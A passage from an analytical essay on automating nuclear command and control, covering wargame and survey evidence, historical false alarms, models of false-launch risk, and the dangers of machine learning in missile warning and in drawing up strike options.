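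Schneider argues that the layout of the command network matters a great deal. If most information and orders pass through one centre, the network is efficient, but an attacker can cut off the whole force by disabling that centre. This tempts the attacker to strike, and it may also push the defender to fire while he still can. A state could let a machine order retaliation when the centre stops communicating, or give that authority to officers elsewhere. It could also build more centres with more connections between them, which strengthens "always" without giving the decision to anyone new.

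### What players did when they feared for their command system

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to test how people respond to this fear. The 580 players, in 115 teams, took part online and at places including military colleges, universities and a weapons laboratory. About 71% of the players were American, and 16% said they had nuclear expertise. The others ranged from students to a former head of state.

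Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country called Our State. In the first scenario, a neighbour of equal strength, Other State, stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed it. In the second, Other State invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions: it had a cyber weapon that could probably cut Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons, it learned that Other State had such a weapon against it and that nobody knew how to fix the weakness, both, or neither. Each team then wrote a plan, and the players filled in surveys about their reasons.

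The players did not strike early, although many strategists would expect a government that fears for its NC3 to do so. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21% of teams with only a cyber weapon used them, as did 11% of teams with both a cyber weapon and an NC3 weakness. No team without a cyber weapon did. Among players whose team had only the weakness, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said that it made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

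But the weakness did lead teams to hand over control. Schneider and colleagues report that "many teams" turned to pre-delegation or automation. They base this on the teams' written plans and give no count, so the game shows that the idea occurs readily to people under this pressure, but not how often they act on it. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another would protect its NC3 by "disabling to bring to an autonomous level". A team without a cyber weapon of its own decided to announce that every nuclear site, including the submarines, could retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

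In one especially worrying plan, the team told its lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and to let Other State know. The briefing had warned that identifying the attacker might take a long time. Under this plan, a computer intrusion of uncertain origin could start a nuclear war, although the team aimed to prevent one.

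The set-up probably made such plans more attractive. The organisers deliberately chose a worst case, and they note that such a weakness is unlikely unless a state has built a highly centralised system with little backup. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* also stresses how hard it is to get into an NC3 system remotely and control it in secret. Each scenario allowed only one move, with no live opponent, so no team had to deal with a false alarm after switching on its dead hand.

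Even so, the results bear on the best argument for automated retaliation, that it lets a frightened leader wait, because the frightened teams in the game waited without it. Teams with a cyber weapon were more aggressive, and 82% of those with the weapon and no weakness used it in the second scenario. Just over 30% of the teams without the weapon included one in their plans anyway. If real governments are as confident, the main benefit of automated retaliation would be to convince an attacker that cutting the enemy's communications would not prevent retaliation.

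### How rare must a false launch be?

A simple model can show when automated retaliation makes nuclear war less likely. The numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an enemy attacks in a serious crisis, hoping to destroy the command system and escape retaliation. The state then switches on a machine that will retaliate even if the leaders are dead. The enemy learns of it, and the chance of attack falls to 0.4%. If *f* is the chance that the machine launches falsely during the crisis, the total risk of war is about 0.4% + *f*. This is lower than the original 1% only if *f* is below 0.6%, or about one false launch in 167 crises.

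A fairer comparison also counts the launches that people would make by mistake. Suppose that leaders who feared decapitation would have fired on a false alarm in 0.3% of crises, and that having the machine reassures them enough to cut this to 0.1%. That reduction of 0.2 percentage points raises the machine's limit to 0.8%. Perimeter's defenders claimed that it reduced the risk of a mistaken launch in this way.

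The calculation assumes that the state switches the machine on only in a crisis. Suppose instead that it runs all the time, serious crises come once every ten years, and the chance of a false launch is 0.1% a year, or one every thousand years on average. Over ten years this adds up to about 1%, more than the 0.6 percentage points that the machine saves in the crisis, so the machine would make war more likely overall.

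It would also be very hard to show that a machine meets the limit. As a rough statistical rule, *n* trials without a failure give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.6% would therefore take 500 crises without a false launch. Engineers could simulate the crises, but a simulation contains only the situations its designers thought to include, and there is hardly any data from real nuclear wars to correct it.

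Safe submarines affect the case for automation more than better software would. If an enemy cannot find the submarines and believes that an order will reach them, he already expects retaliation and has little temptation to attack, so automating the response adds little deterrence. The automated system's error rate stays the same, because it depends on sensors and software rather than on where the missiles are.

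| Illustration | Chance of attack per crisis, people in control | Chance of attack with automated retaliation | Highest false-launch rate at which the machine helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos and one command centre | 1% | 0.4% | 0.6% (1 in 167) |
| Some submarines, weak communications | 0.3% | 0.15% | 0.15% (1 in 667) |
| Safe submarines, reliable communications | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

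The last row depends on a state's communications as well as its submarines. A state with well-hidden submarines but only one fragile transmitter belongs in the middle row, and buying a second transmitter would usually help it more than automating the decision.

Large arsenals once had a similar effect. Cimbala argues in the *Naval War College Review* that the Cold War superpowers had so many missiles and bombers that fairly simple systems for warning, command and retaliation were good enough. He finds cyberattacks more alarming now that the arsenals are smaller. Schwartz and Horowitz also recommend stronger second-strike forces to reduce the appeal of automation, "at least for defensive purposes". That qualification matters because the model covers only whether war becomes less likely, and a government may want automation for some other reason.

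### Officers who refuse, and officers who act alone

Leaders want nuclear weapons to be launched always when ordered and never otherwise, and they can fear that an officer will refuse a valid order or launch without one. Automation is unusual in that it seems to reduce both risks, because a machine does not lose its nerve, feel pity or join a coup.

The two fears call for different remedies, however. To prevent officers from acting alone, a leader can withhold the codes that unlock the weapons, as the Soviet General Staff did, without having a machine make any decisions. Only the fear that officers will refuse orders gives a leader a reason to replace them.

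How much refusal matters depends on where it happens. Suppose each missile crew has a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others. About 80% of the missiles would still launch, and no enemy could base a plan on those refusals. If the same 20% applies to a single team in a bunker through which every order must pass, there is a 20% chance that nothing launches. A distrustful leader would gain most from replacing people with a machine at such a bottleneck, which is also where one sceptical person could do the most good if the alarm were false.

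A leader who fears his own generals may prefer a machine to pre-delegating launch authority to them, as Soviet leaders probably did. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that claims to have automated would be more believable from an autocratic regime known to distrust its military. Such a leader would still depend on the engineers who set the conditions for launch, the technicians who maintain the sensors, and anyone able to alter the code. These people may be harder to watch than a few generals, because he may have no idea whether a programmer has changed a threshold.

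### Giving up control to win a contest of nerve

Besides ensuring that its weapons will launch, a state may want to automate launch to influence what an opponent believes, even if the state would much prefer never to launch. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out this logic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), and *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) applies it to automated launch.

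A threat works only if the other side thinks the threatener might carry it out. When both states have secure second-strike forces, carrying out a nuclear threat would be close to suicide, so the target may well conclude that the threat is a bluff. Schelling described two ways to make such a threat credible.

One reason to remove people is to create a danger that neither side fully controls. Suppose two climbers share a rope, and one wants something from the other. A threat to jump is hard to believe, because the jump would kill both. But the climber can move towards the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in before that happens. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. He saw limited war the same way. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) cites a passage from *Arms and Influence* in which he says that a main consequence of fighting a limited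 war, and perhaps its main purpose, is to raise the risk of a larger one.

The other way is to give up the ability to back down. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, he can no longer swerve, so the other has to swerve and lose, or crash.

A driver can have good reason to swerve without being convinced that the other car's steering wheel is gone. Suppose a driver who keeps going while the other swerves gains 1, the one who swerves loses 1, both get 0 if both swerve, and both lose 100 in a crash. A driver who wants the best average result should then swerve if he thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the other car will keep going.

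Automated launch combines the two methods. It commits the state to fire if an enemy crosses a stated line, and it may also malfunction and fire when no enemy has crossed it. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a computer does not take into account whether a launch is irrational unless somebody programs it to. Pre-delegation and high alert also raise the danger, but both still require a person to choose to launch.

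A state that fears decapitation wants a reliable machine and no false launches. But a state engaged in brinkmanship benefits from the other side's fear of a false launch, so its threat depends partly on weakening the "never" in "always/never", the assurance that weapons will not launch by mistake. Safe submarines do not reduce the motive for brinkmanship, because the state never doubted that it could retaliate.

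### Testing the idea on British voters and MPs

Schwartz and Horowitz tested Schelling's logic with three survey experiments in Britain, and registered their predictions before collecting the data. All three experiments used the same scenario, set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin publicly warns the alliance not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft.

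All participants first read a version of the warning that mentioned no nuclear response. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. People controlled the launch in the ordinary version, while in the automated version Russia's AI would launch if its early-warning systems detected NATO's action. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on.

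In the first study, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one of the two explicit threats. Across both versions, making the threat explicit raised the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it from 35% to 56%, and lowered support for defying the threat from 54% to 45%. People who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the ordinary one, and 20% of them strongly opposed defying Russia, compared with 10.9% of those who read the ordinary version. They also put the chance that Russia would launch by mistake more than 13 points higher.

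The wording may have widened the gap. The automated version stressed that a computer would make the final decision, and the ordinary version stressed that Putin would, which may have reminded readers that he could still change his mind. Schwartz and Horowitz removed both sentences for their second study, which involved about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024. The automated threat was still more believable. Participants who read it were again less willing to defy Russia, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

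The third study, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 members of Parliament. Because the group was small, each MP read both explicit threats in random order.

| Average answer from 117 MPs | No explicit nuclear threat | Explicit threat, people in control | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO defies it | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
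| Opposition to defying the threat, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance that Russia launches by mistake | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs found the automated threat no more believable than the ordinary one; the gap between 38.5% and 39.1% is well within chance. They also did not see a significantly greater risk of accidents. But they were slightly less willing to defy the automated threat, by 0.18 points on the seven-point scale, or about nine percentage points when Schwartz and Horowitz counted only whether an MP supported defiance.

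This effect is statistically significant but not very secure. The reported probability of such a shift on the scale arising by chance is about 4%. The test seems to have been only for an effect greater than zero, and the more common test, which allows for an effect in either direction, would give a probability closer to 8%. The nine-point result is stronger, at about 1%.

Oddly, MPs were more willing to back down even though they did not think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have made the same best guess in both cases but felt less sure of it when a machine was involved, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer, and they may have backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters if they could point to something as unprecedented as an automated launch system.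 The first explanation fits Schelling's argument about risk, while the second is about domestic politics and would apply even if the machine did not change the danger.

Compared with the vague warning, an explicit nuclear threat with people in control raised MPs' opposition to defiance by 0.39 points, and an explicit automated threat raised it by 0.56. About 70% of the effect therefore came from making the nuclear threat explicit, which a leader can do without automating anything. The explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia, because in the first study they made the public see Russia as more dangerous, want more military spending, and become less supportive of giving up British nuclear weapons. Automation did not significantly add to these reactions.

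In the first study, 45% still backed defying an explicit threat, even though most respondents thought doing so would probably lead to a nuclear attack. These people presumably thought that giving way would mean abandoning an ally and perhaps inviting the next demand, which the payoffs in the driving game leave out.

### A commitment that nobody can see

In a game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel works because the other driver sees it happen. Other governments cannot easily see whether a launch system is automated, because it is software in a guarded building. A secret system, as Perimeter was in its first years, cannot deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. If the state announces the system, other governments still have to decide whether to believe the announcement.

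Opponents would have good reason to doubt that the machine is real, because leaders dislike giving up control over decisions of this size. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a state can seek any advantage of automated threats by bluffing, without accepting the danger of a real machine. The best proof would be to show the source code, but this would also show an enemy how to defeat or deceive the system. The secrecy that helps the machine survive an attack therefore makes it harder to convince an opponent that the machine is real.

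Even a real machine might have a hidden off switch. A leader who says he can't stop the launch has a strong incentive to keep a way to stop it, and outsiders couldn't tell whether he had. The experiments did not test this doubt, because intelligence agencies in the story had already confirmed that the system existed and was running. The results therefore measure the effect of an automated threat after the state has solved its hardest problem, which is convincing its adversary that the threat is real. In a real crisis the effect would probably be smaller.

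Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the target does not need to be certain. Recent progress in AI makes it easier to believe that a state could build such a system, and a leader who is losing a war might seem desperate enough to use it. Spies or intercepted messages could confirm the claim. A public announcement also puts the leader's reputation at stake, though only if a lie could later be discovered. The driving game partly supports their reply, since a small chance of a crash was enough there. But if a modest suspicion is enough to frighten an opponent, a leader can also bluff, getting most of the benefit from hints and a few visible tests while keeping the decision for himself.

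### Fear that a rival will automate first

States often justify a dangerous weapon by saying that a rival will build it anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this reasoning in order to reject it. They discuss the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most competent people in every kind of thinking, but the reasoning is easy to apply elsewhere. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two states get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

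Automated launch does not fit the pattern well. Suppose a rival builds a machine that retaliates only after nuclear explosions on its territory. A state that was not planning to attack loses no protection. It faces a new risk of false launches by the rival's machine, but building its own machine would not prevent them, and might remove the officers who could recognise a single strike as a mistake. If each machine had a 0.3% chance of a false launch per crisis, adding the second would raise the chance of at least one false launch to about 0.6%.

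If a rival automates its launch decisions for coercion, a state that copies it afterwards only makes itself worse off. The two are then like drivers in a game of chicken who have both thrown out their steering wheels, and neither can avoid the crash. Because the advantage lies in going first, fear of a rival's automation is most dangerous before either side has built anything, when each may think it has to commit before the other does. A state in that position has a strong reason to build the system quickly and announce it early, but hurrying would mean cutting the testing that could keep false launches rare.

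Copying a rival's automated system makes more sense if that system increases the danger of a sudden attack, for instance by letting the rival strike faster or with less warning. The fear is then again one of decapitation, which stronger communications or safer submarines would address. But a state may not know whether its rival's system is purely retaliatory. The secrecy that makes an automated threat hard to believe also makes a purely retaliatory system hard to recognise, and military planners who cannot tell are likely to assume the worst.

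Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing could be justified if the rival were certain to race, but that this is rarely certain, and a state's own conduct affects what the rival does. Their argument applies to both races. A government that automates because it expects others to do so gives them reason to expect the same of it.

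## Could warning of an attack be left to machines?

A machine can launch in response to an attack only if it receives information that an attack is under way. Computers already produce most of that information, and officers decide whether to believe it.

### How a warning reaches an officer

American officers check reports from infrared satellites against ground radars because different things cause false alarms in the two kinds of sensor. A fire on the ground can look like a rocket launch to an infrared satellite but gives a radar nothing to track, while space debris can cause a false alarm on radar without looking like a launch to the satellite.

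The best public description of how officers use this information is Hart and Goldwater (1980), *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators who investigated the warning system after several false alarms. Computers compared each heat source with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground have similar signatures, but making the system less sensitive would have risked missing a real launch.

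The satellites, and the radars that watched for missiles from submarines, sent their data directly to four command posts: NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Pentagon's war room and a backup in Maryland. NORAD also analysed the data and sent its results to the other three. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's results with what came straight from the sensors.

If the data suggested a threat, the command posts held a missile display conference, in which duty officers evaluated the detection. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, more senior people joined a threat assessment conference and could order steps to protect the forces. Only the last stage, a missile attack conference, included the president. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine ones and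 69 about possible threats. Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences over those eighteen months, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

Computers do more of this work today. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) reports that American early-warning radars must track many objects at once, tell different types apart, and calculate where each came from and where it will land. The sensors already use simple forms of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*. People at the radars and at NORAD still judge whether a report is valid.

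### What machine learning would add

Machine learning is most promising for classifying objects. Agahi describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Hruby and Miller suggest comparing the heat of a suspected launch with earlier launches from the same place. Real examples exist for this task because states test their missiles. The Soviet Union launched 50 to 60 a year in the early 1980s, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*

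Another possible use is predicting where a hypersonic glider will go. Hruby and Miller describe a system that would match the glider's flight so far with the manoeuvres it could make and the valuable targets it could reach. Few test flights have taken place, so much of the training data would have to be simulated. The system would also tend to predict a valuable target because its designers had assumed the glider would be heading for one.

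Software could also combine the satellite, radar and intelligence reports into one picture, which is called data fusion. Agahi reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would do this and find connections analysts might miss.

The most ambitious use would be to forecast an attack from intelligence before any launch, as the KGB tried to do with VRYaN. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, doubt this can work. Software can search huge amounts of data for unusual activity, but nobody has examples of what precedes a nuclear attack. A state preparing to strike first may also look much like one that fears a strike and is getting ready to launch on warning.

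### Four false alarms

In October 1960 an early-warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. Officers quickly understood that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A trained system would probably have done no better the first time, because its designers would have had to think of the moon when choosing the training data. Once they knew about the problem, they could have fixed it with a simple rule giving the moon's position.

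On 9 November 1979 screens at NORAD showed a massive Soviet attack. The Archive says that software simulating an attack, used to test NORAD's computers, had somehow passed its data to the live display, though press reports blamed a technician for loading a training tape. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* stresses how convincing the false alarm was, since the pattern matched an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles and appeared at all four command posts at once. Missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews went to their aircraft, and at least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that after about six minutes the satellite data had not confirmed any missiles.

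A trained system might have done worse than the officers in 1979. Because there are no recordings of real attacks, its designers would have trained it on simulated ones. The false data was a simulated attack, so it would have matched what the system had learned to recognise. The officers discovered the error by checking the sensors. A machine could do the same, but only if the simulated data had not entered the sensor feeds it checked.

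At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's screens began to show submarine missiles. The officers soon concluded that the data was false, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

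The fault was in a 46-cent chip. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some zeros to twos. Three days later, NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The same thing happened, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

The error that caused this alarm entered after the sensor data had been analyzed, so better analysis would not have prevented it. Ordinary software that checked each outgoing message against the data it came from would have prevented it, and NORAD afterwards added such a program. It also changed the format of the test messages.

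In 1983 the Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was responsible for alerting the leadership. According to Horowitz and colleagues, a siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", and the system gave the report its highest level of confidence. Petrov later said he had a funny feeling in his gut and put the chance of a real attack at 50%. He told his superiors the system had malfunctioned.

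Petrov's alarm is the one that machine learning might have prevented. The usual explanation is that the satellite mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust, and a system trained on enough such reflections could have learned to tell them apart. With too few examples, it might have made the same mistake with equal confidence. Horowitz and colleagues suggest the simpler improvement of displaying "flash", what the satellite had measured, instead of "launch", the computer's interpretation.

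In another incident, in March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four real missiles from a submarine in a training exercise, and early data on one of them suggested it might land in the United States. The warning led to a threat assessment conference. Better trajectory software might have settled the matter sooner. But Congress's General Accounting Office thought such alarms could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions" (*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, 1981).

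### How often would an alarm be real?

Even a very accurate sensor can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. Suppose also that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years.

Over a billion days there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. About 9% of its alarms (990 of 10,990) would be real.

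If a second sensor of the same quality were added, and its errors were independent of the first's, both sensors would detect 980 of the 1,000 attacks. Both would give a false alarm on the same day once in ten billion days. If both report an attack, the chance that it is real is above 99.9%.

This result depends on the sensors making different mistakes. If the second sensor repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms, a billion days would produce about 1,000 false double alarms and 980 real ones, so only about half of double alarms would be real.

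| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | False double alarms in a billion days | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None, except by coincidence | 0.1 | above 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 9% |

Much of the protection therefore comes from keeping the two sources separate, and a model that combines them can remove it. Suppose the satellite and the radar remain fully independent, but one model reads both and gives a single verdict. If, once in a million days, the model reports an attack that neither sensor detected, only about half of its alarms are real. To keep the share of real alarms above 99.9%, the model would have to add less than one false alarm in a billion days, or 2.7 million years.

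A fusion model can also weaken the second source as an independent check. If the satellite has reported a launch, the model can reasonably treat a faint radar echo as more likely to be a missile. But an officer who then sees "radar confirms" may think he has two independent reports when the second partly repeats the first. He can avoid this mistake if he also sees the radar data before the model combines it with other data. Comparing NORAD's results with the direct sensor data helped officers recognise the false alarm in June 1980.

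The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. If a crisis raised the daily chance of attack from one in a million to one in 1,000, the chance that an alarm from the single sensor was real would rise from 9% to about 99%. Somebody has to estimate that daily chance. If a forecasting program wrongly put it at one in 1,000 when it was still one in a million, an alarm that was probably false would make officers almost certain of an attack. An ordinary error in the forecast and another in the sensor could together lead to disaster.

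The real system produced far more alarms at its early stages than the sensor in the example. Officers held 78 conferences on possible threats in 1979, about one every five days. If the daily chance of attack was one in a million, fewer than one in 200,000 of these conferences would have concerned a real attack. The officers therefore had to dismiss nearly all of the alarms, which they did.

### Could machine warning make war less likely?

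At a January 2025 debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that every minute spent working out what is happening leaves one less for the decision. If computers can classify a missile or work out its path faster, she said, the United States should use them. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning, if states introduce it properly.

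Faster software could give the president at most three more minutes, because that is how long the warning teams take to assess the satellite data in Blair's timetable. Hruby and Miller accept that the improvement for ballistic missiles may be modest, but they expect a larger one for hypersonic gliders.

The argument from accuracy is more convincing. Software does not get tired, and it can notice when a sensor starts giving strange readings, which might reveal a fault before it causes a false alarm. Horowitz and colleagues also point out that a leader who can see that an enemy is not preparing to attack has less reason to strike first. Hruby and Miller conclude that AI would probably be stabilising if states used it with today's satellites and radars and managed the risks.

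The *Texas National Security Review* article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that warnings about AI often assume that armed forces will act against their own interests. Armed forces want their systems to work, test them strictly, and dislike giving up control. The article also describes a danger in trusting machines too little. Officers lose the benefit of a good system if they ignore it when it correctly marks an alarm as false.

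The case for using machines in attack warning is strongest for a machine that gives officers reasons to doubt an alarm. If it leads officers to dismiss a real attack, a state with a secure second-strike capability can still retaliate later, whereas a machine that confirms a false alarm may help start a war. For a state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike, a missed attack could be the worse error, so it has a reason to set the alarm to go off on weaker evidence and accept more false alarms.

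### Missing data, deception and opaque errors

Paul Scharre, who argued against Mineiro, asked what data anyone would use to train a system for nuclear war. No state has ever fired a nuclear missile at another. He expects AI to fail in a nuclear crisis because it performs badly in situations outside its training data.

His objection applies more to some tasks than to others. There are many recordings of missile launches, so a system can learn what a launch looks like. But it has no examples for learning whether a launch is the start of an attack, which is what the officers at NORAD have to judge. Scharre also worries that a system might work well for years in peacetime, so that people stopped checking it, and then fail in a crisis. This would be automation bias, because people would be trusting the system based on a record that included no crises.

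Even a long record without false alarms would be weak evidence that they are rare. Ten years without one is about 3,650 days. By the 3/*n* rule, which also applies to tests of automated retaliation, that record shows with 95% confidence only that false alarms occur less than once in about 1,200 days. Showing that they occur less than once in 100,000 days would take about 820 years. Engineers could test the system faster by replaying old sensor data, but the recordings would cover ordinary peacetime events rather than a crisis.

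An enemy may also try to deceive the system. Hruby and Miller warn that someone could corrupt a model's training data or feed it signals designed to make it misclassify them. An attacker might want to hide a real launch, and a third party might want to fake one. People can be deceived too, but officers at four command posts may become suspicious for different reasons. Four copies of the same model would probably all make the same mistake, and their agreement would look to people like independent confirmation.

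If a trained model makes a mistake, its designers may be unable to explain why. Older systems had this problem too. NORAD's commander admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure of November 1979, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the chip suspected in the 1980 failure had not failed again in tests. But the officers in 1980 could see that the numbers made no sense without understanding the fault. A modern model might produce a false but believable picture of an attack. Hruby and Miller doubt that people would always notice such an error or could reach their own answer in time.

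### Warning without an officer's judgement

A state could remove people from warning without building a doomsday machine, by letting an alarm raise its forces' alert level or start the leader's countdown before any officer had judged whether the alarm was valid.

In 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews upon "any indication" of a missile attack. This made the alert close to automatic, because the officer had nothing to decide. That is why the crews started their engines even though NORAD had seen no launch. After the June alarms, SAC effectively put judgement back into the step by telling the officer that under most conditions he should first compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors.

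According to Hruby and Miller, Russia's warning system automatically alerts the country's leaders when it detects a launch. The duty officer reports the warning through a separate channel and can argue that it should go no further if he suspects an error. Someone in Petrov's position could still object, but the leaders might already have received the alarm by the time they heard his objection.

General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress in February 2020 that he favoured having people on the loop instead of in it for detecting nuclear missiles, because machines are faster. Hruby and Miller describe how an early alert might work. If analysts had already seen preparations at a launch site and a satellite then detected a launch there, the system could warn leaders before radar confirmed the launch, and correct the warning later if necessary.

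On Blair's timetable, sending the first alarm straight to the president would save up to three minutes. At the 1979 rate of possible threats, the system would also call him about every five days. He would soon learn to ignore the calls, or the designers would raise the threshold and risk missing an attack. If alarms were rare, the president would receive one that no officer had checked, perhaps at night, and know that his time to respond was already running out.

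Automatically raising the alert level looks safer, because commanders can reverse it. According to Time, Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that nobody would do anything irreversible based on ambiguous computer information. But in 1985 GAO, the government's auditor, told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

Another government can also see an alert and respond to it. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980, a US defence official questioned by journalists would not rule out that an American alert could set off a Soviet one and start a chain reaction. If each side automatically raised its alert level in response to the other's, a single false alarm could bring both forces close to launch without anyone deciding that there was a threat.

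Precautions can also continue after the reason for them has gone. On 3 June 1980, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because its departure was part of a procedure that had already begun. An automated alert would need a reliable way to cancel precautions already under way.

A state could also remove officers gradually to save money. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that if governments came to trust a warning system completely, they might employ fewer watch officers or none. After years of correct reports, the officers would look like an unnecessary expense, even though their main purpose is to catch the system's rare errors.

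## If machines draw up the options, does the leader still decide?

Once officers judge a warning to be real, someone has to tell the leader his options. On Blair's timetable, an American president has about a minute to hear them, and he chooses from a list that military planners wrote long before the crisis.

Whoever draws up the list of options has a great deal of influence over the decision. If planners narrow forty possible responses to three, they have ruled out thirty-seven before the president chooses. They have also decided which targets to group together, how many weapons each target needs, and what to tell the president about the consequences. A state could hand much of this work to software without giving a machine authority to launch, and it could still truthfully say that a human makes the final decision.

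### What software could take over

The best evidence of AI in nuclear work is for its use in analyzing intelligence and other data. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes STRATCOM's commander, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret "vast data streams". The quoted remarks don't establish whether any of the analysis would reach a president's briefing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) says more broadly that AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise, but it names no particular system.

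Retargeting, or assigning weapons to new targets during a conflict, is much better documented in conventional war. AI Frontiers describes how American and Israeli forces used AI in the 2026 war with Iran to track possible targets and divide them among thousands of strikes. American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. According to the same article, nuclear forces probably don't need anything similar, because nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance.

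Mobile missile launchers are an exception. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, gives the example of a launcher somewhere in a forest. If the intelligence is slightly out of date, the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to destroy it.

Faster software would help only modestly, because the launcher can keep driving while the missile is in flight. Suppose the launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour. Thirty minutes after a sighting, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If software cuts the delay to ten minutes, the area shrinks to about 140. But a long-range missile takes another thirty minutes to arrive, and with that time included, the area shrinks only from about 5,030 square kilometres to 2,230, still far more than one warhead could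 cover. Speed helps most when the weapon is already nearby, and Vaddi suggests a conventional weapon circling over the region, which might make the nuclear one unnecessary.

Computers can estimate the blast damage and deaths from a nuclear strike using the size of the weapon and the number of people nearby, though fires and weather make the totals uncertain. They have much less evidence for predicting how the enemy would reply, because that depends on what a few leaders would decide in a situation that has never happened. A program would have to rely on history, exercises and fiction.

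The ranking of the options depends on predictions and on somebody's choice of what to measure. Suppose a program ranks options by expected deaths. A limited strike would kill 100,000 people and leave a 10% chance of an all-out war that kills 100 million, so the program scores it at 10.1 million deaths. Waiting would kill nobody at first but leave a 12% chance of the same war, so it scores 12 million, and the program recommends the strike. If the chance of war after waiting were 10%, the program would recommend waiting. Nobody can measure the difference between those two chances, and a leader who sees only the ranking won't know that the recommendation depends on it.

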